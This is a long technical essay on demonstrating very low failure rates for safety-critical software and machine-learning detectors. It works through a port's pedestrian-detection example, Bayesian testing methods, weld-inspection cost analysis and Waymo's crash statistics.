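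How small a failure probability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though others have cited them for one. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Requirements have also grown stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the requirement for the proposed British version of a later reactor, the EPR, was one in a billion.

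### When the rule holds

The mix of demands in the test must match the mix in real use, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose that 1% of the port's demands happen in fog, and that the detector misses one person in ten in fog but nobody in clear air. Its true miss probability is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. If the port tested only in clear weather, the detector would pass every time.

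Even one situation missing from the test records can invalidate the result. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function. If one rare combination of inputs switches that mode on but never occurred in the test records, the problem won't show up in even a very long record without failures. In another case he reports, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

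The demands must also be independent. If the port stages 300 different scenes and repeats each one 100 times with almost identical images, it has 30,000 results but may have little more than 300 independent ones. Those would support a claimed miss probability no lower than 1 in 100.

Somebody must recognise every failure. If a tractor happens to stop for a container just before it reaches a dummy, the port may record a success even though the detector never detected the dummy.

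Finally, the system must stay the same, because results from before a software update are for a different detector. If a test reveals a fault and the developer fixes it, restarting the count from zero can be too lenient, since the fix may not work or may introduce new faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier finding that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference.

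Daniels and Tudor think these conditions rule out the method for most software. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the zero-failure rule would support a failure probability below 1 in 20,000, even though the next run is certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years without failing.

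Ladkin agrees that the rule does not suit an operating system, which accumulates a long history of inputs between restarts. He argues that it suits software that returns to the same starting state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. The port can bring its detector closer to that case by restarting it every day, both in testing and in service. Restarting would not protect the detector from faults that depend on the date, so the port would have to look for those separately. The rule's conditions are even harder to meet when the software has learned components.

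### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing is likely to continue. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so that the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An observer who started with no preference among the possible values of λ would, after the clean run, give each value a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over those weights gives

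P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a failure-free record gives only an even chance of surviving as long again. After 30 years without a failure, the port would have about a 97% chance of getting through the 31st year without one, but only a 50% chance of getting through another 30. A program would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

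An observer can draw a stronger conclusion from a short test only by starting with a stronger belief in the program's reliability. In one published example, an observer wants a 1,000-hour test without failures to justify a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing. One starting belief that would allow this already puts the chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

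Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem either, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and later fixes improve reliability less and less. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six other programs towards a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. By their estimate, finding the last fault alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

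### Why redundancy does not remove the problem

Another idea is to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable ones. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. It fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together on a given run is about 3 × (1/1,000,000)², or 3 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run a second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each version separately in a feasible time.

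The whole gain comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, engineers can conclude from the individual failure rates only that the system's chance of failing in an hour is between zero and about 1 in 100. To narrow the range, they would have to measure how often two versions fail together. But joint failures have to be at least as rare as the system's target requires, so measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

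A moderate amount of testing can also mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

There is good reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team's program is more likely to defeat another's. Redundancy can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which voting among three versions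 reduced failures by a factor of 5 to 9. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it is tiny compared with the reduction you would expect from multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

The same applies to the port's scanners, which bring the miss probability down to 1 in a million only if they fail independently of the detector. If the same fog or dirty window blinds both (a common-cause failure), the combined miss probability could be as high as 1 in 10,000. Testing the pair directly to show 1 in a million would take 3 million demands.

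### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot show that a system meets its failure target, an assessor can use Bayesian inference to add other evidence, such as a careful design or good results in simulation. The assessor uses this evidence to state a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone has a complete distribution in mind. If the assessor picks a convenient curve, its shape adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and after a test with no failures those assumptions can determine the result.

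Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for driverless cars, the assessor states only three things:

- an engineering goal ε, which is a failure probability well below the claim *p*
- the confidence θ, before the test, that the system meets this goal
- a floor below which the failure probability cannot lie, because tyres burst and hardware breaks even when the software is perfect

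Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test.

When the test has no failures, this worst prior has only two possible values. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε. Of all the values that meet the goal, this is the one that makes a clean test least likely, so the result does the least to support it. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, because a system that only barely breaks the claim has the best chance of slipping through. After *n* clean demands, the confidence that the claim is true is

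θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives *n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (*p* − ε). Suppose the port's goal is 1 miss in a million, a hundred times better than the 1 in 10,000 it wants to claim:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 52,000 |

A port that is 90% sure needs a quarter of the testing that the zero-failure rule requires. A port that is 50% sure needs the full amount, and one that is less sure needs more. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road testing.

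Even a confident assessor can need more testing under this method. If the goal is only slightly stricter than the claim, say 9 misses in 100,000, the 90% case needs about 75,000 clean demands, because the two values are hard to tell apart by testing. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about how far below the goal the system might be.

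A single miss greatly increases the testing needed. With a floor of 1 in a billion, the port that was 90% sure would need about 123,000 demands after one miss, compared with 47,000 under the ordinary rule. The worst prior now puts the good detector at the floor, where a miss is least likely, so the miss counts heavily against the belief that the detector was good.

Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to updated systems. Suppose the port installs a new version of the detector after completing its 7,500 clean demands. If the port is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 2,100 more clean demands. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 19,000, which is more than the first version needed, because the port stated its 90% confidence for the old version only.

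Salako and Muhammad compared the conservative method with a complete prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With the complete prior, an assessor would need 4,602 demands without a failure to claim a 99% chance of handling the next 46. When they kept only three facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number rose to about 47,000. The difference comes entirely from the rest of the prior's shape, which an assessor would find hardest to defend.

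These calculations still assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a version without that assumption. Salako and Muhammad report that even small correlations between results can make a significant difference.

### Evidence for the prior

The port's saving depends on being 90% sure that its detector misses no more than 1 person in a million, so it needs evidence for that confidence too. It might point to the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for somebody who starts with no opinion, *n* successes in *n* past projects justify a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed. A developer would need eight successes out of eight to justify 90%. A success here is a detector that misses no more than 1 person in a million. Showing this would take 3 million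 clean demands for each of the eight detectors, and each of those tests would be far harder to carry out than the already difficult test the port wanted to replace.

One reply is that careful development is better evidence that software has no dangerous faults at all than that it fails at some particular tiny rate. Rushby and colleagues write the chance of surviving *n* demands as

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

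where *P* is the probability that the software is free of such faults and *q* is its failure probability if it isn't. However large *n* becomes, the result never falls below *P*. If an assessor is 99% sure that the software is fault-free, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, and testing is needed only to guard against the other 1%. They suggest that this is what aviation's levels of rigour have been providing all along.

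The explanation is attractive because it gives a meaning to objectives that have no obvious link to a failure rate, but it needs a value for *P*. Rushby and colleagues proposed two experiments to estimate it. One would ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. The other would count systems in service that had never failed. Certifiers' opinions would be weak evidence on their own. Littlewood and Strigini had complained in 2011 that the industry kept little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices worked, despite using them for decades.

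Another reply is to base the confidence on a simpler part of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could have a backup that only brings it to a safe stop. The backup would contain no learned software, so engineers could verify it by established methods. The port could make the same argument for a scanner with a few hundred lines of code, but it would still need to show that the scanner covers the situations where the detector fails.

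Rushby and colleagues also point out that aircraft can enter service before there is enough evidence to justify a lifetime of operation. A few aircraft can start with enough evidence for six months. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six with a larger fleet. The port could begin with two tractors in a part of the yard where people seldom walk. This limits how many people are at risk while there is little evidence, but those people are still at risk, and somebody has to decide openly that the risk is acceptable. A failure-free start there would also provide little evidence about safety in the busier lanes, where the operational profile is different.

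Salako and Muhammad accept that for very strict targets the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result, and that research is still needed to find cases where such beliefs are justified. The conservative method has the advantage of expressing the belief as a single number, which a sceptic can challenge. If the port cannot defend a figure above about 50%, it has to run all 30,000 demands.

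## Why machine-learning components are harder to show safe

A run of 30,000 demands without a miss supports the port's claim of 1 miss in 10,000 only if the tests resemble real use, the results are independent, somebody would recognise any miss, and the detector stays the same. All four conditions are harder to meet when the software learned from examples.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for the aviation, rail and car industries, points out that what a learned component does is largely determined by data rather than by written instructions, as in ordinary software. It also calls learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, meaning that chance affects their results. But *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) notes that once training is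 over, the same input always produces the same output. As with ordinary software, the uncertainty is about which inputs will come up.

### From test accuracy to missed people

Suppose the developer reports that the detector is 99.9% accurate on 100,000 test images. That is one error in 1,000, ten times the port's target. The miss rate could be far higher, because accuracy also counts images with nobody in them. If only 2,000 of the images contain a person, the detector could miss the person in 100 of them, or 1 in 20, and still be 99.9% accurate.

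A missed image is not the same as a missed person, though. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames before it is too late to brake, and the tractor stops if the detector recognises the person in any of them. The same error rate per frame is then consistent with very different error rates per demand:

| How the misses are spread | Misses per frame | Failed demands |
|---|---|---|
| Independently over all frames | 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
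| Half come from people missed in every frame | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All come from people missed in every frame | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The top row is not believable, because whatever hid a crouching worker in one frame, such as dark clothes against a dark container, is still there a tenth of a second later. The port therefore has to count failed demands directly.

The same correlation reduces the amount of independent evidence. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames is 50 minutes of video. If that video shows 100 people for 30 seconds each, the port has about 100 independent results, which can support a claim of at best 1 miss in 33.

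Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show how to convert one unit to the other for a car that must obey stop signs. They start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver, and use the number of signs over that distance to calculate the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. From that chance, the frame rate and the car's rule for combining results from successive frames, they work out how many frames the detector must get right. In their example, it must detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

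A requirement like this needs careful wording, because if the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet it while never detecting 1 sign in 20. The limit on false alarms is less than 1% per frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector just inside that limit could report a non-existent stop sign about every three seconds, so other software in the car would have to filter these out.

### Deciding what counts as a pedestrian

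An ordinary brake controller can have a complete written specification, such as "apply full pressure within 0.2 seconds of the signal", and a tester can check each result against it. Nobody can write a complete specification for "pedestrian", because it would have to cover cases such as a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a trailer, a driver leaning out of a cab, and a photograph of a person on the side of a van.

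Training images take the place of the rule. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that a specification made of examples will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the component responding sensibly to cases that lie between its examples.

A test based on a specification will miss any situation the specification omits. If the port's test includes nobody kneeling or lying down, a clean result is no evidence of how the system handles people in those positions.

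Kläs and colleagues include such gaps in the calculation. In their example, a car's detector may miss at most 2 stop signs in 1,000, and the developer wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. If the test images are perfect and the car never leaves the conditions it was designed for, fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images is enough. They then suppose that 1 use in 2,000 falls outside those conditions, for instance because a car tested for German roads has crossed into France. Since no test can represent everything outside the intended use, they count all of these uses as misses. That leaves about 1.5 allowable misses in 1,000 for the tested conditions.

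The port's target is 20 times stricter. Under this worst-case assumption, 1 demand in 10,000 falling outside the tested conditions would use up the entire allowance.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Somebody has to mark where the people are in each test image, and will sometimes overlook one. Kläs and colleagues assume, again pessimistically, that every wrong label hides a miss. With 0.1% of labels wrong, the detector must have fewer than 64 misses to pass, instead of 149. For the port, a labelling error rate of 0.1% is ten times the failure target, so the detector could not pass even with a perfect score.

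The port can reduce labelling errors by having several people mark each image independently. Rechecking only the images where the detector and the label disagree would never find a person whom both had missed. Staged tests largely avoid these errors because the testers know where they put the dummy, but the port would then have to show that the detector responds to dummies as it does to people.

### A yard that keeps changing

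The port's operational profile can also change after the test. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. If 5% of demands occur at night, it misses about 1 person in 17,000 overall and meets the target. If the port adds a night shift and the share rises to 50%, the same software misses about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the target rate.

The National Academies describe this as a common problem when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one with different patients, such as military veterans. Training methods make the problem worse, because they reduce the average error partly by accepting more errors in rare cases. Failures therefore tend to cluster in the conditions an ordinary test samples least. If low winter sun affects 0.1% of the port's demands, a test of 30,000 demands includes about 30 of them. Thirty results without a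 miss support only a claim that the system misses no more than 1 in 10 demands in those conditions, and a miss rate of 1 in 10 there would by itself produce 1 miss in 10,000 demands overall.

A learned component can also rely on a coincidence in its data. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If everyone in the port's training images wears an orange jacket, its detector may have learned to recognise orange jackets rather than people. Test images from the same yard would not expose the fault, because everyone in them wears the jacket too, but the detector might miss a visitor without one.

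The port will eventually find situations that the detector handles badly, and the usual remedy is to collect more images and retrain it. The National Academies regard this cycle as a requirement for systems in open environments, where new kinds of object keep appearing. But retraining can change the detector's response to any image, even one unrelated to the new images. If the port stages 100 demands a day and retrains every 90 days, each version gets 9,000 tests. Even if the detector passes them all, they support only a claim that it misses no more than 1 demand in 3,000.

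The port could test more quickly, or retrain less often and leave known faults in place for longer. It could also carry over some confidence from the previous version, but it would then have to justify its belief that the new one is no worse. Trying many versions also makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If ten versions are all just worse than the limit, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if their results are independent. If a developer reports only the version that passed, the evidence for its safety is weaker than it appears.

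### Building an estimate from small regions

One response to an uneven pattern of failures is to estimate the failure rate separately for each kind of input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed an early model of this kind for classifiers, which are components that sort inputs into categories. It has four steps:

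1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from recorded data how often an input will fall in each cell.
3. Sample inputs at random within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency in use, and add up the results.

With three large invented cells in place of a huge number of tiny ones, the port's calculation looks like this:

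| Condition | Share of demands | Miss probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Dusk | 9% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.000018 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 200 | 0.00005 |
| All conditions | 100% | about 1 in 13,000 | 0.000077 |

Fog accounts for 1% of the demands and about two-thirds of the misses. If fog rose to 2% of demands and daylight fell by the same amount, the overall miss rate would be about 1 in 7,900 and the detector would no longer meet its target.

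Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. They measured the smallest distance between points of different classes and divided the square into cells slightly smaller than that, which gave a 250 by 250 grid. The estimated error probability was 0.0049. A plain average over the cells gave 0.0030, which was too low because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where most of the errors were.

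There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the classifier got 1.8% of its test points wrong. If those points were typical of real use, 1.8% is a fair estimate of the error probability, and it is almost four times the model's estimate. Second, the paper gives an upper confidence bound of 0.0049, practically the same as the estimate, but applying the paper's formula to the variance it reports gives about 0.0088. Either the column headed "variance" holds standard deviations or the bound is too low.

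One of the method's assumptions could make a classifier look better than it is. Most cells contain no recorded data, so nobody knows their correct answer. For these cells, Dong and colleagues treat the classifier's own most common answer as correct. A classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout a cell would get a perfect score there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

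For photographs, there are far too many cells to examine them all, so the method compresses each image to a few numbers, estimates frequencies from those, and tests only a sample of small regions around recorded images. The main case study simulated an underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The researchers traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it was inspecting. They could not set a firm safety target because there were too few records of how well human divers and remote operators perform the same task.

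They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds images altered to provoke mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error probability for the underwater vehicle. But for a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, it reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that such a large loss could make the robot less reliable overall. A developer who measured only resistance to altered images could have concluded that adversarial training had improved the robot.

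For the port, the method has a more basic gap. It assesses whether the software classifies an object correctly, but not whether it locates the object, detects it in time and keeps track of it. A tractor can hit somebody whom its detector recognised correctly but half a second too late. The small regions around each image also mostly represent slight changes to the pixels, whereas a worker who kneels down changes the image much more. Dong and colleagues accepted that it is hard to justify assuming that errors are independent between cells, but doubted at the time that any equally rigorous model could use weaker assumptions.

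### Looking for rare failures

If a detector seldom fails within a region, random sampling is inefficient because the detector will handle nearly all the sampled images correctly. To estimate a failure probability of 1 in a million to within about 10%, the port would need about 100 million random images.

Dong and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures in stages. The port would generate several thousand variations of an image and rank them by how close the detector came to missing the person. It would keep the worst tenth, generate new variations near those, and repeat. If it takes six rounds of keeping the worst tenth to reach actual misses, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁶, or 1 in a million. In the ideal case, about 5,400 images a round, or roughly 32,000 in all, would give the same 10% precision.

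Another approach is importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately includes more difficult cases than would occur in normal use and then corrects for the excess. With the invented figures in the table above, an ordinary test of 30,000 demands would include 300 in fog and produce one or two misses there, too few for a useful estimate. If the port makes half the tests foggy, it can expect about 75 misses in 15,000 foggy demands. It then multiplies the miss rate in fog by fog's true share of demands, 1%. The typical error in the fog part of the estimate falls from about 80% to about 12%.

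Both methods save a lot of computing, but neither measures how common fog is. If the true share is 2% instead of 1%, fog's contribution doubles, however precisely the port has measured the miss rate. Splitting can search only the images that the simulator can produce, and a detector may respond differently to simulated and real fog. These methods are most useful to the port for finding weaknesses and for measuring the miss rate in conditions it already knows are difficult.

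### When 60 out of 60 is not enough

The port may not need to know the exact failure rate if it only has to choose between a learned component and its current way of working. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through such a choice for software that inspects X-ray images of welds. Three of the paper's five authors work at HSE.

The software sorts each image into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles in the metal) or lack of penetration (weld metal not filling the joint). In a test on 246 images, it classified 231 (94%) correctly. It classified 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as having no anomaly. It identified all 60 cases of lack of penetration.

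The study compares three strategies. In manual inspection, a person examines every image for £350 and never makes a mistake. In full automation, repairs follow the software's answer. In the hybrid strategy, an inspector checks an image only if the software reports cracking or lack of penetration. The expected costs per image, including repairs and failures, are:

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
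|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The last row is surprising, since the software made no mistakes on that defect, but 60 successes don't show that the error rate is zero. Di Francesco and colleagues start with a flat prior, which treats every combination of probabilities for the four answers as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each answer to the 60 real ones. One of the resulting 64 images has the answer "no anomaly", so the software has an estimated 1 in 64 chance of passing a weld with this defect as sound.

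A failure has an uncertain cost. About three-quarters of failures are minor and cost around £50,000, while the rest cost £240,000 on average, so the mean is £97,500. The expected cost of the automated strategy for this defect is then:

- passed as sound: 1/64 × £97,500 = £1,523
- mistaken for cracking, so both repairs are needed: 1/64 × £4,000 = £63
- mistaken for porosity, so both repairs are needed: 1/64 × £3,500 = £55
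- correctly identified and repaired: 61/64 × £3,000 = £2,859

The total is £4,500, which matches the published figure apart from small differences in the published simulation. Manual inspection costs £350, plus £3,000 for the repair. With the same prior, the software would have needed 271 correct answers out of 271 to be cheaper for this defect.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that favour the inspector. First, the calculation includes the full cost of a failure for every missed defect of this type, as if every such weld went on to fail. If only one in ten did, the automated strategy would cost about £3,130, less than manual inspection. Second, the study assumes a perfect inspector, which it describes as unrealistic but uses as the hardest standard for the software to beat. If the inspector missed 1 in 82 of these defects, manual inspection would cost as much as the automated strategy.

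Most welds are sound, so the best strategy overall again depends on the operational profile, in this case how common defects are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid strategy is cheaper than manual inspection when more than 84.5% of welds are sound. It saves £306 on each sound weld and loses an average of £1,666 on each defective one. A contractor whose welding got worse could fall below the threshold without noticing.

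Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate how much further testing is worth. They compare the cost of the best strategy given current knowledge with the average cost if the operator could learn the software's true error rates before choosing. For welds with lack of penetration, manual inspection is currently the best choice. At the mean failure cost, the software would be cheaper if it passed fewer than about 1 in 270 of these welds as sound, and the test results leave roughly a 20% chance that it does. Knowing the true error rates would be worth up to £5,107 for 100 images with this defect, and real tests are worth less because they are imperfect. For sound welds, more testing is worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice of strategy.

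This is a useful way to decide where to test, since it directs money to results that could change a decision. But it is too lenient as a test of ALARP. The study treats the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it would save, whereas British law requires an employer to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The study also counts only financial costs. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for preventing a death, even a 1 in 10 chance that a failed weld kills somebody would add £226,400 to the mean cost of a failure, more than tripling it.

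### What the guidance asks for

Paterson and colleagues set out a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between common and rare cases.

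AMLAS requires developers to explain where each requirement came from, but lets them choose the numbers. In the stop-sign example, the safety requirements become a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position. The detector must reach the same score in rain, fog and glare, and with signs that are damaged or partly hidden. Because the score combines different errors, a detector can miss more signs and still reach 0.90 if it raises fewer false alarms. The score also cannot be converted directly into a probability of missing a sign. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect developers to show separately that a detector with this score meets the original safety requirements.

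The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, because the training methods give little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance. They want designers to list the scenarios a system will face, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough data to meet it, with a separate team gathering the test data. They also admit that some assumptions are impossible to check before a system enters service, such as that the unfamiliar objects used in tests resemble those it will meet later.

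They cite ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international technical report on AI and functional safety. It offers information but sets no requirements, so a developer cannot use compliance with it as evidence of safety. They also recommend UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Their chapter on engineering these systems leaves designers to decide what miss rate is acceptable in each scenario and how many tests would demonstrate it.

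The port can fill in those numbers itself. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of demands, and the port allots half of its target of 1 miss in 10,000 to fog and half to all other conditions. The detector may then miss 1 person in 200 in fog and 1 in 20,000 otherwise. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 600 foggy demands and 60,000 others, all without a miss. This is twice the testing of the original plan, but it lets the port recalculate when conditions change. If a bad winter doubles the share of fog, the same results support a claim of only about 1 miss in 6,700, so the port must slow the tractors down or keep people out of the yard on foggy days.

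## What driverless-car mileage can and cannot show

The port has only 20 tractors, so it would need 60 years of normal work to collect those 60,000 demands. Driverless taxis, which also rely on learned software, cover millions of miles a week. The largest American fleet has now driven far enough to give convincing evidence about injuries, but not about deaths.

### The mileage needed

American roads have about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure rule to that rate. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) adds that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance,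 and 10,000 cars about six weeks.

Proving a modest improvement takes much more driving. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, compared with 3 for human drivers, a difference no test could detect. Over 11 billion miles, the averages would be about 96 and 120. Chance typically moves the cars' total by about ten, so a test would detect the difference about four times in five.

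Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. Later experience has not overturned this. The hundreds of millions of miles now on record come mostly from taxis carrying passengers, which means that much of the evidence came after the public was exposed to the risk.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash data. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The next release from Waymo runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles. Its percentages imply these counts:

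| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the table assume the human figure is exact, which makes little difference because that figure is based on billions of miles. In the bottom row, for example, if Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, its cars would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and if it were 0.62, they would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing 8.8 and 0.62 by the human figure of 58 gives 15% and 1% of the human rate, or reductions of 85% and 99%.

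Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official traffic mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. This weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

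The injury benchmark also includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, so underreporting adjustments cannot have inflated the 95% figure.

A critic could still object that the average driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It points to an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used a somewhat tougher benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. This only partly answers the objection, because people who drive newer cars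 are not necessarily better drivers. Waymo also accepts that beating human drivers does not show that its cars are safe enough, and makes that judgement in a safety case before each release.

### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The most useful outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in four cities, using only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion miles with human drivers. Those counts give about 1.3 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.1 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Carrier Management (2026) reports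 an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the four-city average rate.

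Deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgement. American regulators require driverless-car companies to report even trivial contacts, and the IIHS researchers judged about 22% of the incidents they examined to be reportable or possibly reportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied a different written rule and got about 27%. If the count of 64 rose in the same proportion, it would be 79, and there would still be a reduction, but of about 61% instead of 68%.

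The IIHS study also relied on mileage that Waymo supplied, because no other company had published enough. Outsiders cannot easily check the total. But if Waymo's cars had not actually reduced injury crashes, the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. If it had overstated the mileage by 10%, the true reduction would still be about 80%. Independent audits would still be worthwhile, particularly for small companies or single cities, where an error could alter the conclusion.

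### What remains unknown about deaths

Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category and publishes no separate count of them, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo taxi at a red light and dies, the crash counts. Leaving out such crashes would be unfair unless the human benchmark left them out too.

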